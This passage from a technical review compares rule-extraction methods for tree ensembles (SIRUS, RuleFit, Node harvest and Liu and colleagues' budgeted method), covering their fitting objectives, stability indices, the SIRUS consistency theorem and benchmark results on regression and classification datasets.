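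Correlated rules need to be read together. Two of the ozone rules split on the height of the inversion base, one at 2110 feet and the other at 2960. Judging by their means, they differ on only about one day in ten, and Bénard and colleagues note that their weights, 0.14 and 0.10, are diluted as a result. Their combined weight of 0.24 would be the second largest on the list. Together they contribute 3.7 to the prediction when the base is below 2110 feet, 2.5 when it is between the two thresholds and 1.6 when it is higher. On warm days with the base below 2110 feet, the rule that combines temperature with the lower threshold adds another 2.1. Reading any one of these rules alone would lead someone to underestimate how much the height of the inversion base matters to the model.

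None of these numbers measures the effect of changing a variable. The list gives an ozone level of 14 for days with visibility below 150 miles and 7 for clearer days, but the hazy days also differ in temperature and in the state of the air above the city, so clearing the haze would not necessarily halve the ozone. In a factory, the readings on the list may be symptoms of a fault or its cause. For the semiconductor data, Bénard and colleagues recommend that engineers look at the six listed rules first when they investigate better settings. The engineers would still need a trial on the production line to find out whether keeping a sensor below 5.51 reduces the failure rate.

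## What changes when rules are chosen by predictive fit?

SIRUS selects rules by frequency and then uses regression mostly just to weight them. RuleFit, Node harvest and the method of Liu and colleagues use regression both to select rules and to weight them. Each takes a large pool of nodes from a tree ensemble and fits weights to minimise squared error on the training data, under a restriction that sets most weights to zero. The restriction is a penalty in RuleFit, an averaging condition in Node harvest and a budget in the method of Liu and colleagues.

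### A penalty on the weights

RuleFit starts from boosted trees. Friedman and Popescu grow each tree on a random subsample of the cases and add a hundredth of its prediction to the running model before growing the next, so each tree depends only slightly on the earlier ones. They also choose each tree's size at random. With their default settings, about two fifths of the trees make a single cut and more than a fifth have five or more leaves, so the pool contains both short and long rules. A run of 333 trees gives roughly 2,000 rules.

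RuleFit then chooses the weights that minimise

Σ (Yᵢ − a₀ − Σ a_k · r_k(Xᵢ) − Σ b_j · Xᵢⱼ)² + λ (Σ |a_k| + Σ |b_j|)

where r_k is 1 if a case meets the conditions of rule k and 0 if not. The terms with b_j are optional and let the original variables enter as straight lines, with extreme values clipped. They help because a rule is a step, and many steps are needed to imitate a line. The penalty is the lasso, and λ is set by its effect on prediction error for new cases. It usually sets 80 to 90 percent of the weights to zero.

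That still leaves a long model. On the Boston Housing data, which cover 506 neighbourhoods, RuleFit kept 215 terms. These are four of the nine most important, with weights in thousands of dollars of median house value:

| Term | Share of neighbourhoods | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage of lower-status residents (linear) | all | −0.40 |
| Distance to employment centres < 1.40, pupil-teacher ratio > 17.9 and lower-status residents < 10.5 percent | 1% | 10.1 |
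| Rooms > 6.62 and nitric oxide < 0.67 | 23% | 2.26 |
| Rooms > 6.64 and nitric oxide < 0.67 | 21% | 1.30 |

The last two rows are practically the same rule. Most neighbourhoods that meet one condition on rooms also meet the other, and together the two rules raise their predicted value by $3,560. RuleFit has no grid of cut points, so it doesn't merge the rules. On a decile grid they would have been a single path.

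The rule with the weight of 10.1 covers only five neighbourhoods, two in Back Bay and all three in Beacon Hill, where houses were exceptionally expensive. The lasso discourages rules that cover so few cases. A rule that covers 1 percent of the cases varies about a fifth as much as one that covers half, so it needs five times the weight to have the same influence, and its penalty is five times as large. The Back Bay and Beacon Hill rule still reduced the error enough to enter the model.

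### An average over overlapping groups

Meinshausen began with a different problem. A tree puts every case in exactly one leaf. One could pool the nodes of many trees and search for the set that divides the cases in the same way with the smallest squared error, but no efficient algorithm for this search is known. Node harvest solves an easier version, in which a case may belong to several selected nodes:

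minimise Σ (Yᵢ − Σ w_g · μ_g)², with every w_g ≥ 0 and Σ w_g = 1 for each case i

Both inner sums run over the nodes g that contain case i, and μ_g is the mean response in node g. The problem is a quadratic program (a squared objective with linear constraints), which standard software can solve.

One of Meinshausen's examples uses 250 runs of a climate model, each with different settings of 29 parameters, to predict the temperature change over 50 years. Of 1,000 candidate nodes, 14 received a weight that mattered. A new run fell into five of them:

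| Node mean | 1.98 | 1.97 | 1.94 | 2.30 | 2.14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.06 |

The weighted sum is 1.994. The weights for a new case may not add up to 1, so Node harvest divides by their sum, here 0.99, and predicts 2.014. A RuleFit weight adjusts the prediction, whereas a Node harvest weight is a group of similar cases' share of an average.

The averaging condition also makes the method hard to overfit. Every fitted value is an average of training responses, and every node must contain at least five cases, so the model cannot reproduce the training data exactly, even with far more nodes than cases. In Meinshausen's experiments, adding candidate nodes kept improving the predictions slightly, and he used the same settings for every dataset without tuning.

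An analyst who wants fewer nodes can limit the sum of all the weights. The weights of the nodes containing any given case add up to 1, so the weighted average share of the data in a selected node equals 1 divided by the sum of all the weights. With a limit of 3, the selected nodes contain at least a third of the cases on average. On the Housing data, this limit cut the list from 74 nodes to 40 and raised the unexplained variance from 0.25 to 0.28.

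If several candidate nodes contain exactly the same training cases, Node harvest keeps one of them at random. So if two sensors single out the same faulty items, the list could show one sensor on the first run and the other on a rerun.

### A budget for rules and conditions

Liu and colleagues fix the length of the list directly. Each node j in the ensemble has a weight w_j and a switch z_j, which is 1 if the node supplies a rule and 0 if not. After subtracting the mean from the response, the method minimises

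½ Σ (Yᵢ − Σ w_j · g_j(Xᵢ))² + (1/2γ) Σ w_j²

where g_j is the node's mean for cases inside it and 0 for the rest. The second term is a ridge penalty, included mainly to speed up the computation. Three constraints apply:

- A node with z_j = 0 must have a weight of 0.
- The sum of a_j · z_j may not exceed a budget K. If every a_j is 1, K is the number of rules. If a_j is the node's depth, K is the total number of conditions on the list.
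- For each node j with D_j descendants, the switches of those descendants may add up to at most D_j · (1 − z_j).

The last constraint stops the method from selecting a node together with its descendants. In the earlier ozone example, the node for warm days has two descendants, one for warm, hazy days and one for warm, clear days. If the method selects the node for warm days, the limit on selected descendants is 2 × 0 = 0, so it can select neither. Otherwise the limit is 2, which has no effect. Two rules from the same tree therefore never overlap, but rules from different trees can.

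Problems with such on-off switches are called mixed-integer programs, and they are hard to solve because there are so many possible selections. Liu and colleagues use a formula that gives the best weights for any selection, so only the switches remain to be chosen. The error is a convex (bowl-shaped) function of the switches, so a tangent drawn at any selection never rises above it. At each step, their algorithm picks the selection with the lowest error according to the tangents so far, computes its true error and adds a new tangent there. The tangents give a lower bound on the error, and when the lowest true error found equals that bound, no better selection exists.

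This method chose 20 rules from 100 trees of depth three, grown on 1,000 cases, in under two seconds, while the commercial solver Gurobi had not finished after three hours. For larger ensembles, a faster approximate version optimises one tree at a time.

### How much accuracy the lists keep

Liu and colleagues illustrate the gain by predicting household income from the answers of 4,000 respondents to the 2022 General Social Survey. On data not used for fitting, a single tree with four leaves reached an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.28. A boosted ensemble of 500 trees of depth six, equivalent to 32,000 rules, reached 0.55, and ten rules extracted from it reached 0.50.

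Their benchmark covers 25 regression datasets with 398 to 40,768 cases. They extracted lists of 10 to 25 rules from boosted ensembles using the approximate algorithm and tested them by five-fold cross-validation. With ten rules, the median loss of R² relative to the full ensemble was about 10 percent, so an R² of 0.80 would fall to 0.72. With 25 rules, the median loss was about 5 percent.

The strongest competitor was FIRE, an earlier method by two of the same researchers that also selects rules with a penalty. The new method's R² was about 8 percent higher than FIRE's with trees of depth three, 20 percent higher with depth five and 50 percent higher with depth seven. It also did better than RuleFit and two methods that prune whole trees.

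The larger margins call for some caution. Liu and colleagues describe RuleFit as keeping every rule at the full depth of the ensemble, but Friedman and Popescu also take rules from internal nodes, so their lasso can choose a short rule from a deep tree. A version restricted to the leaves would be at a greater disadvantage with deeper trees. RuleFit is also not designed for lists of 25 rules or fewer.

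The benchmark did not include SIRUS or Node harvest, and Liu and colleagues did not measure stability. Their results show that a well-chosen short list can predict nearly as well as its ensemble, but not whether the list would beat a SIRUS list of the same length or contain the same rules after a refit.

Meinshausen compared Node harvest with a version of RuleFit that used the same 1,000 forest nodes, fitting each method on half the data and testing it on the other half. The table gives the unexplained variance for four datasets, with the average number of selected nodes in brackets for the two rule methods.

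| Dataset | Random forest | Single tree | RuleFit | Node harvest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.31 (32) | 0.34 (97) |
| Housing | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.18 (60) | 0.25 (74) |
| Diabetes | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.58 (36) | 0.59 (75) |
| Machine | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.86 (62) | 0.27 (47) |

RuleFit is nearly as accurate as the forest on three datasets but does worse than a single tree on the computer data. Node harvest is less accurate than RuleFit on those three but has no such failure.

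Node harvest's advantage appears when the data are noisy. Meinshausen added random noise to the training responses, with three times their variance. On all four datasets, node harvest then had the lowest error of the five methods he tested. On Housing, for example, its error was 0.39, compared with 0.46 for the forest and 0.66 for RuleFit. On Ozone, Diabetes and Machine, RuleFit was worse than always predicting the mean.

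Both methods chose too many rules to read comfortably. Bénard and colleagues put the typical list length at 30 to 50 rules and criticise both methods for it. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem with a budget that lets the analyst set the length.

### Do short lists need deep rules?

A model needs rules with at least three conditions to represent an interaction among three variables exactly. Friedman and Popescu simulated 5,000 cases with 100 variables, eight of which affected the response. Three of these mattered mainly when all were high together. RuleFit's second most important term captured this interaction with the rule x1 ≥ 0.35, x2 ≥ 0.45 and x3 ≥ 0.45. On a scale where a constant prediction has an error of 1, the model's error in estimating the true function was 0.18, compared with 0.43 for a model whose rules used one variable each. SIRUS could not have included that rule at its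 usual depth of two, though pairs of conditions could have captured part of the pattern.

Liu and colleagues predicted how long 21,023 intensive-care patients stayed in the unit. A boosted ensemble of 1,000 trees reached an R² of 0.32, ten rules extracted from it reached 0.31, and a single tree reached 0.21. Four of the ten rules have three conditions, and one of these four adds 2.35 days to the predicted stay for patients who received invasive ventilation in the first 24 hours, did not start in the cardiac surgery unit and had no non-invasive ventilation.

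A rule with three conditions does not prove that three variables interact, since other rules in the model can cancel part of its effect. Friedman and Popescu therefore test for interactions in the model as a whole. They measure how much of the model's average response to a set of variables is left unexplained by smaller sets, and compare it with results on artificial data without interactions. On the Housing data, two of RuleFit's nine most important terms are rules with three conditions, and each uses the number of rooms or the percentage of lower-status residents, but the test found no three-way interaction involving either variable.

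Depth also has a statistical drawback, as the error bounds of Liu and colleagues show. The bounds compare the extracted list with the best combination of rules that someone who knew the true function could choose from the same ensemble under the same budget. With high probability, the list's error is at most a constant multiple of that ideal list's error, plus terms that shrink roughly in inverse proportion to the number of cases.

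If the budget limits the number of rules, the main extra term in the bound grows with that number times the maximum depth. If it limits the number of conditions, the term grows with that number. In effect, a rule with six conditions adds about as much to the bound as six rules with one condition each.

The bounds assume normally distributed noise and an exact solution, and measure error at the training inputs. They do not guarantee that the ensemble contains good rules. They also concern only predictions, so two lists with no rules in common can satisfy them equally well.

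Simulations support this account of depth. When the true function was a linear combination of five variables, limiting the number of conditions gave more accurate lists than limiting the number of rules. On real datasets, limiting conditions produced shorter rules but made little difference to accuracy.

The RuleFit and Node harvest papers support a depth of two less firmly than Bénard and colleagues suggest. Friedman and Popescu say that the best tree size depends on the unknown target function. Meinshausen limited nodes to two variables for interpretability, and he notes that both methods might do better on some datasets without this limit. Deep trees are therefore a useful source of rules if the method can also stop early on a branch. The benchmarks compare different methods, not long and short rules within one method, so their margins do not show how much the deep rules add.

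### A good fit does not make a rule return

None of the three objectives contains a term for whether a rule would be selected again on new data. If two candidates are near-copies, Liu and colleagues' budget favours including one and using the other place for a different rule. That is sensible for prediction, but the choice between the copies depends on a tiny difference in fit, much as with the lasso. The ridge penalty does not prevent this, because it can only share weight among rules on the list.

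When rules are chosen by predictive fit, a longer list can also drop rules that a shorter one included. In SIRUS, lowering the frequency threshold only adds rules before the regression sets the weights. When a method instead picks the best list of a given length, the best ten rules may not include all of the best nine. Liu and colleagues show how to force each longer list to include the shorter one, and doing so lost little accuracy on four datasets. This makes the lists consistent across lengths but doesn't make them consistent across samples.

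Four of the ten rules in the intensive-care list split on the number of distinct diagnosis codes, at 7.5, 8.5, 16.5 and 21.5. Another subtracts 0.97 days from the predicted stay when the volume of air per breath varies widely, which Liu and colleagues interpret as a sign of less severe illness. With more than 14,000 patients in the training data, the broad finding that ventilation and complex diagnoses go with longer stays would probably reappear if the model were refit. Nobody has tried to reproduce the rule about variable breaths, so the medical interpretation rests on a rule that may not reappear.

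Selection by frequency, by contrast, can miss real but rare patterns. The rule for Back Bay and Beacon Hill describes a real group of very expensive neighbourhoods, but a forest would seldom find it because a bootstrap sample includes all five neighbourhoods only about a tenth of the time. SIRUS would exclude the rule anyway because it has three conditions. Leaving it out hurts the prediction of house prices, but a rule that rests on five cases is a poor guide to what generally drives them.

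The two approaches can be combined to some extent. An analyst can include stability when tuning a fit-based method, as Yu did with the lasso in her brain-imaging study. Stability can also enter through the budget of Liu and colleagues, because the charge a_j can be any number fixed in advance. They tried charges based on the number of rules, conditions and variables, but one could also charge more for a node whose path occurs in few trees, provided the forest uses a grid of cut points. With a high enough charge, the Beacon Hill rule would drop out again.

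## How is stability measured, and what has been proved about it?

Whether a rule would come back in a second fit is something an analyst can measure. Bénard and colleagues use the Dice-Sorensen index, which compares two rule lists:

S = 2 × (number of rules on both lists) / (length of list 1 + length of list 2)

If one list has 10 rules, the other has 12 and they share 8, then S = 16/22, or about 0.73. The shared rules make up 80 percent of the shorter list and 67 percent of the longer one, and S is the harmonic mean of these two percentages. Identical lists score 1, and lists with no rules in common score 0. By convention, two empty lists also score 1, so a threshold that no rule can pass counts as perfectly stable.

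The Jaccard index, a common alternative, divides the number of shared rules by the number of distinct rules across both lists. For the same pair it gives 8/14, or 0.57. The two indices always agree on which of two pairs of lists is more similar, but their values differ, so scores from two papers are directly comparable only if both use the same index.

### What changes between the two fits

An analyst can produce the second list in three ways, and the same method can get a very different score from each.

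The mildest test of stability is to rerun a method on the same data, changing only the random trees. RuleFit failed this test on the semiconductor data. Bénard and colleagues ran it twice and got 14 rules, then 30, and no rule on one list used the same set of variables as any rule on the other. Two runs of SIRUS gave the same six rules. Bénard and colleagues also prove that the rerun score of SIRUS tends to 1 as the number of trees grows, unless the threshold p0 exactly equals the frequency some rule would have in an infinitely large forest. SIRUS's stopping rule for growing trees uses a target score of 0.95.

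A resample changes part of the data. In ten-fold cross-validation, the stability score is the average of S over the 45 pairs of fits.

Stability can be measured by fitting the model a second time on an entirely new sample, drawn independently from the same population. *Utilizing stability criteria in choosing feature selection methods yields reproducible results* (2020), a study of microbiome data, describes this as the ideal way to measure stability, and Bénard and colleagues use it in their definition. Since a second sample is rarely available, they report scores from cross-validation.

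### How to read a cross-validated score

With the 330 days of ozone data, each training set has 297 days, and any two training sets share 264 of them, or eight ninths. The two fits are therefore far from independent.

Overlap between training sets can make a rule list look more stable in cross-validation than it would be on fresh samples. In the earlier example, a rule's frequency averages 0.050, with a standard deviation of 0.010 between samples, and the threshold is 0.045. By a rough calculation, the rule would pass in only one of two fresh samples 43 percent of the time. If a frequency responds to individual cases roughly as an average does, its values in two overlapping training sets have a correlation of 8/9, and they typically differ by a third as much as values from fresh samples. The rule then passes in only one of the two sets 13 percent of the time. A list with six rules that always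 pass and six borderline candidates like this one would have a stability score of about 0.96 in cross-validation and 0.87 on fresh samples.

A cross-validated score of 0.80 therefore means that replacing a ninth of the cases changes about a fifth of the rules. In a new study, probably fewer than four fifths of the rules would return. The overlap between training sets matters less when comparing methods on the same folds, since it raises all their scores.

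Cross-validation suits one situation that Bénard and colleagues describe, in which engineers repeat an analysis after adding a small batch of new items. Even the fresh-sample score could overstate stability for a second factory or another year's weather, because it assumes that both samples come from the same population.

An analyst with plenty of data can get closer to the definition of stability by splitting the cases in half and fitting SIRUS to each half. The halves share no cases, but each fit uses only half the data, so the score will usually be too low for the full dataset. Bootstrap samples have an intermediate amount of overlap, with two samples sharing about 63 percent of their distinct cases. Scores from different resampling schemes are therefore not comparable.

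### Near misses

The index treats two rules as either the same or different. Suppose two fits to the ozone data share nine of their ten rules, and the tenth is "temperature below 65" on one list and "temperature below 70" on the other. These two rules give different results on only about one day in ten, but the score is 0.9, the same as if the second list had a rule about wind speed instead.

For variable selection, statisticians have proposed indices that give credit for choosing similar variables. *Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features* (2020) compares several of them on all 16,384 pairs of subsets of seven variables. Their results differed strongly from those of an index without such credit. *On the Stability of Feature Selection in the Presence of Feature Correlations* (Sechidis, Papangelou and colleagues, 2019) also addresses stability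 when variables are correlated. For rules, one could define similarity as the share of cases on which two rules agree. SIRUS would probably score higher, but so would methods that switch between nearly identical rules, so the ranking of methods could change.

### Chance agreement and list length

Two lists can also agree by luck. Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, set out five properties that a stability measure should have:

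- It is defined for lists of different lengths.
- It falls whenever the selection of individual items varies more.
- It stays within fixed bounds.
- It reaches its maximum only when all the lists are identical, and always does so then.
- Its expected value is constant, conveniently zero, if the selection is random.

None of the 15 published stability measures examined has all five desired properties. The Dice-Sorensen index lacks only the last, correction for chance. If a method picks k of d candidates at random, the expected index is k/d, so longer lists score higher by chance alone.

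Their own measure has all five properties. It takes the variance of each item's selection (in or out) across the lists, averages it over all candidates and compares it with the value expected from random selection. For two lists, their formula reduces to

corrected S = (S − k/d) / (1 − k/d)

where k is the average length of the two lists. In the example with 10 and 12 rules, k is 11, and the correction depends entirely on d:

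| Candidate rules (d) | k/d | S | Corrected S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.39 |
| 81 | 0.14 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| 11,745 | 0.001 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

The ozone data allow 11,745 rules, 81 with one condition and 11,664 with two conditions on different variables. The correction has no effect with that many candidates, but a forest does not choose evenly among them. If the response were pure noise, an average one-condition rule would have a frequency of 0.012 and an average two-condition rule a frequency of 0.0003, so nearly all the most frequent rules would have one condition. The row with 81 candidates is therefore the fairer baseline, and using it lowers the score only slightly. The correction matters for datasets with two or three variables, which allow few rules.

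Correcting for chance agreement would not help the competing methods. RuleFit and Node harvest produce longer lists than SIRUS, so chance agreement, if anything, raises their stability scores more.

The correction also misses a source of agreement that may be more important. Its baseline assumes that random lists are independent, but two training sets in cross-validation share most of their cases, and so most of their accidental patterns. A useful check would be to shuffle the response, rerun the whole cross-validation and see how high the score is when the inputs have no real relation to the response. The experiments on SIRUS do not include this check.

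Nogueira and colleagues also derive confidence intervals from their result that the measure equals Fleiss' kappa, an established index of agreement between raters. In simulations with 100 independent lists, their 95 percent intervals contained the true value about 94 percent of the time. But lists from resamples of one dataset are not independent draws from the population, so an interval computed from them mainly reflects the number of resamples, not what a fresh sample would give.

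A single score also doesn't show which rules are reliable. Suppose lists have about ten rules and score 0.80. Eight rules might appear on every list while the other two change each time, or a dozen or so rules might each appear on 80 percent of the lists. An engineer could rely fully on eight rules in the first case but on none in the second. Printing the share of folds in which each rule was selected next to that rule would show the difference.

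A list with a high stability score can still be incomplete. Nogueira and colleagues used a lasso to select from 100 simulated variables, 50 of them relevant. When the variables were strongly correlated, the lasso tuned for predictive fit alone selected 12 irrelevant variables and missed 38 relevant ones. When tuned for both fit and stability, it selected no irrelevant variables but missed 39 relevant ones.

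### Why free cut points score zero

Without a grid of cut points, two independent samples with continuous inputs almost surely give lists with no rule in common, so the fresh-sample score is zero. CART places a free cut halfway between two neighbouring observations, so a second sample can repeat a cut at temperature z only if the midpoint of two of its days' temperatures is exactly z. A sample of any size has finitely many midpoints, and each has probability zero of equalling z.

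Bénard and colleagues therefore divide the data into deciles before measuring the stability of competing methods, which otherwise use free cuts.

Cross-validation would hide the problem because two training sets share most of their cases, so a cut halfway between two particular days can appear in both. A method with free cuts can therefore have a cross-validated stability score well above zero when the stability it is meant to estimate is zero.

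The zero is partly an artefact of exact matching. A coarser grid makes matching more tolerant, so scores from deciles and from 20 groups are not comparable.

### The theorem

Bénard and colleagues prove that the fresh-sample score of SIRUS tends to 1 as the number of cases n grows. More precisely, the probability that two independent samples give identical lists tends to 1. The theorem has six conditions:

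- Each tree grows on a subsample drawn without replacement. Its size, aₙ, grows without limit but becomes a vanishing share of n.
- The number of trees grows without limit.
- The inputs have a joint probability density that is positive everywhere, and the density of each input is continuous and bounded.
- The response is bounded.
- The threshold p0 does not equal the limiting frequency of any rule.
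- The ridge penalty λ is positive.

The limiting frequency of a rule is the probability that a random tree would contain it if the tree were grown on the whole population. Such a tree would cut at the true deciles and always make the cut that reduces the variance most. Its only randomness would come from the random subsets of variables and from exact ties.

This probability is easy to work out for first cuts. Suppose each node considers three of nine variables at random, each variable has a single best decile, and no two variables are equally strong. The first cut then goes to the strongest of the three variables considered. From the strongest variable to the seventh strongest, the limiting frequencies are 0.333, 0.250, 0.179, 0.119, 0.071, 0.036 and 0.012, and for the two weakest they are zero. No other one-condition rule has a positive limiting frequency.

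The printed ozone list is clearly some way from such a limit, because it contains two rules on temperature alone, with cuts at 65 and 70. With unlimited data, every tree that splits first on temperature would cut it at the same decile, unless two deciles tied exactly, so one of the two rules would disappear.

### How the proof works

The first step is to show that each rule's frequency converges to its limiting frequency. The sample deciles approach the true ones, and the variance reduction of each cut approaches its population value, so the trees increasingly choose the same cuts as the ideal tree. When two cuts are tied in the population, the trees choose between them with probabilities that converge to fixed values. The condition on the density ensures that the deciles converge quickly enough.

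The frequency must also stop varying from one sample to another. The variation due to the trees vanishes as their number grows. For the variation due to the data, the proof uses the bound

variance of pₙ(P) ≤ (aₙ / n) × ξ

where pₙ(P) is the probability that a random tree contains path P, given the data, and ξ is the variance of this probability for trees grown on separate subsamples. Since ξ cannot be larger than 1/4, the bound shrinks to zero if aₙ/n does.

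The second step concerns selection. The grid allows only a finite number of paths, and each has a limiting frequency above or below p0. Once every estimated frequency is close enough to its limit to be on the same side of p0, SIRUS selects the same rules from any sample. If a rule's limiting frequency were exactly p0, its estimate could keep falling on either side however much data there was. In the example with nine variables, the rule on the sixth variable would have this problem if p0 were 3/84.

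Finally, the weights converge. With the selected rules fixed, the penalised squared error approaches its population value. The ridge penalty keeps the weights bounded and ensures that only one set of weights minimises this error, so the estimated weights approach that set. SIRUS drops the rules with a weight of zero, and two large samples end up with the same list.

Two steps seem to need a little more than the six conditions. Bénard and colleagues treat the redundancy filter as a fixed procedure that adds no instability. But the filter uses frequency to choose which rules to keep, and two interchangeable rules can have the same limiting frequency. Rules 7 and 12 in the computer data would tie if no ideal tree cut cache before memory. Small fluctuations could then determine which one stays, even in very large samples.

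The other gap is in the step that removes rules with zero weight. An estimated weight can converge to zero without ever being exactly zero, so a rule that passed the threshold but uses an irrelevant variable could have a tiny positive weight in one sample and zero weight in the next. An extra assumption would close each gap.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem gives no convergence rate, so it doesn't show how much data is enough. The amount needed depends on how close the limiting frequencies are to the threshold p0. The table gives the probability that a rule is selected in only one of two fresh samples when its limiting frequency is 0.005 or 0.001 above p0. It continues the earlier example, in which a frequency has a standard deviation of 0.010 with 330 cases, and assumes that this standard deviation halves whenever the data quadruple.

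| Cases | Standard deviation | Gap of 0.005 | Gap of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 330 | 0.010 | 43% | 50% |
| 1,320 | 0.005 | 27% | 49% |
| 5,280 | 0.0025 | 4% | 45% |
| 132,000 | 0.0005 | 0% | 4% |

With a frequency gap of 0.001, even 5,000 cases give results hardly better than chance. Such gaps are realistic, since the three least frequent rules on the ozone list have frequencies of 0.043, 0.040 and 0.039.

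The bound in the proof is too loose to give a useful guarantee for finite samples. For a rule with an average frequency of 0.05, ξ can be as large as 0.05 × 0.95. If each tree uses 1,000 cases, the bound guarantees a standard deviation of at most 0.005 only when the full sample has at least 1.9 million cases. The true variation is probably much smaller, but the proof does not show this.

The theorem's setting also differs somewhat from that of the experiments. The theorem assumes that each tree is grown on a share of the data that shrinks to zero as the dataset grows, but the experiments use standard forest settings, which give each tree a bootstrap sample as large as the dataset. It also assumes that the inputs have a density, which the categorical inputs in several of the datasets do not. Finally, it fixes p0 in advance and uses the same value for both samples, whereas an analyst with a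 new sample would tune p0 again and might get a longer or shorter list.

The limiting list is the one this kind of forest would select with unlimited data, so it may not be the best short description of the population. It would still lack the exclusive-or patterns that greedy two-level trees miss.

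## When do the rules stay the same across resamples?

The stability theorem for SIRUS applies as the sample size grows to infinity, so the evidence for datasets of a few hundred cases has to come from experiments. In the main experiment, Bénard and colleagues compared SIRUS with RuleFit and Node harvest on eight public regression datasets. They ran ten-fold cross-validation ten times on each dataset and averaged the results. The table gives the stability of the rules between folds (the Dice-Sorensen index, where 1 means identical lists), with the average number of rules in brackets.

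| Dataset | Cases | Inputs | RuleFit | Node harvest | SIRUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | 330 | 9 | 0.22 (21) | 0.30 (46) | 0.62 (11) |
| Mpg | 398 | 7 | 0.25 (40) | 0.43 (43) | 0.77 (10) |
| Prostate | 97 | 8 | 0.32 (14) | 0.23 (41) | 0.58 (9) |
| Housing | 506 | 13 | 0.19 (54) | 0.40 (40) | 0.82 (6) |
| Diabetes | 442 | 10 | 0.18 (25) | 0.39 (42) | 0.69 (12) |
| Machine | 209 | 6 | 0.23 (44) | 0.29 (42) | 0.86 (9) |
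| Abalone | 4,177 | 8 | 0.31 (58) | 0.38 (35) | 0.75 (8) |
| Bones | 485 | 3 | 0.59 (5) | 0.52 (13) | 0.96 (1) |
| Mean | | | 0.29 (33) | 0.37 (38) | 0.76 (8) |

SIRUS had the highest score and the shortest list on every dataset. Fresh samples would probably give lower scores for all three methods, because any two training sets in the cross-validation share eight ninths of their cases.

The Bones dataset inflates the averages. SIRUS keeps a single rule there, and its score of 0.96 means that only about two of the 100 fits chose a different rule. Without Bones, the averages are 0.73 for SIRUS, 0.35 for Node harvest and 0.24 for RuleFit.

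Because the index is a proportion, a long list can score poorly even when many of its rules recur. On the diabetes data, two Node harvest lists of 42 rules share about 16, two SIRUS lists of 12 share about eight, and two RuleFit lists of 25 share four or five. Node harvest therefore finds more recurring rules than SIRUS, but about 26 other rules in each list change from fold to fold, and someone with only one list cannot tell which rules recur.

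### What stability costs in accuracy

The next table gives the share of variance each method left unexplained. The single tree is a pruned CART tree, and the second column of figures comes from a version of SIRUS with a much longer rule list.

| Dataset | SIRUS | SIRUS, about 50 rules | Node harvest | RuleFit | Single tree | Forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
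| Mpg | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Prostate | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Housing | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Diabetes | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Machine | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Abalone | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Bones | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

With its usual short list, SIRUS is nearly as accurate as the forest on the diabetes data. It beats the single tree on Diabetes, Ozone, Prostate and Machine, ties it on Mpg, and does worse on Housing, Abalone and Bones. RuleFit has lower error than SIRUS on all eight datasets. Bénard and colleagues describe SIRUS as slightly less accurate than RuleFit, which is fair for most of the datasets but not for Housing or Abalone, where the gaps are 0.14 and 0.20.

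Part of the loss in accuracy comes from tuning the threshold p0 to trade accuracy for stability. Bénard and colleagues also tested a longer list by lowering p0 until the forest supplied 100 rules. The redundancy filter left about 50 of these, roughly as many as in a RuleFit or Node harvest list. The error then came within 0.01 of RuleFit's on five of the eight datasets, but not on Housing, Abalone or Bones.

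Stability fell to about 0.5, from 0.7 or 0.8 with the tuned threshold. This is still higher than the averages for Node harvest and RuleFit, so choosing rules by frequency seems to help even when the lists are equally long. But SIRUS's lead over Node harvest shrank from 0.39 to about 0.13. By this rough comparison, two thirds of that lead came from keeping the list short.

Abalone, where the task is to predict a shellfish's age from its size and several weight measurements, is a different kind of failure. Here, 50 rules reduce the error only from 0.66 to 0.64. The decile grid explains little of the gap, because a forest limited to decile cuts has an error of 0.49.

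The ban on negative weights may explain why SIRUS does badly on Abalone. Node harvest has the same ban and also does badly there, with an error of 0.61, while RuleFit allows negative weights and reaches 0.46. An abalone's measurements rise together, but the relation between one measurement and age can reverse once the others are known. A heavy abalone tends to be old, but of two with equally heavy shells, the one with more meat may be the younger. A regression can express this by giving meat weight a negative coefficient, which SIRUS cannot do for its rules. This explanation remains a guess without a test of SIRUS that drops the constraint.

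### Adding irrelevant variables

The test added three shuffled copies of every variable, so the ozone data had 36 inputs instead of nine. The stability of SIRUS changed by at most 0.04 on seven datasets, but fell from 0.96 to 0.78 on Bones. The error changed by at most 0.04 on any dataset, and it went down on Prostate and Abalone.

The forest's default settings explain much of this robustness. Each node considers a third of the variables, which means 3 in the original ozone data and 12 in the enlarged data. Temperature is still a candidate at the root of a third of the trees, and the root still considers three of the nine real variables on average. All 12 root candidates are shuffled copies in only about 1.4 percent of trees. A shuffled copy seldom gives a better split than a real variable, so the frequencies of the good rules hardly change.

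The copies are irrelevant variables, not correlated ones, so the test does not show how correlation affects SIRUS. Bénard and colleagues report the test only for SIRUS, so it also does not show whether RuleFit or Node harvest would have done worse.

### Nineteen classification datasets

Bénard and colleagues tested the classification version more widely, on 19 datasets with between 155 and 8,124 cases. Besides RuleFit, Node harvest and CART, the rivals included three methods that do not start from trees:

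- RIPPER builds rules one at a time with a greedy search and prunes them.
- CBA (Classification Based on Association rules) searches the data for combinations of conditions that often occur together with a given outcome.
- BRL (Bayesian Rule Lists) starts from a similar search and uses a Bayesian model to arrange a few of the patterns into a short list.

The table shows averages over the datasets. The error is 1 − AUC. BRL has no result for one dataset, so its averages cover the other 18.

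| Method | Rules | Stability | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIRUS | 16 | 0.73 | 0.13 |
| BRL | 6 | 0.66 | 0.19 |
| CBA | 30 | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| CART | 9 | 0.51 | 0.19 |
| Node harvest | 30 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
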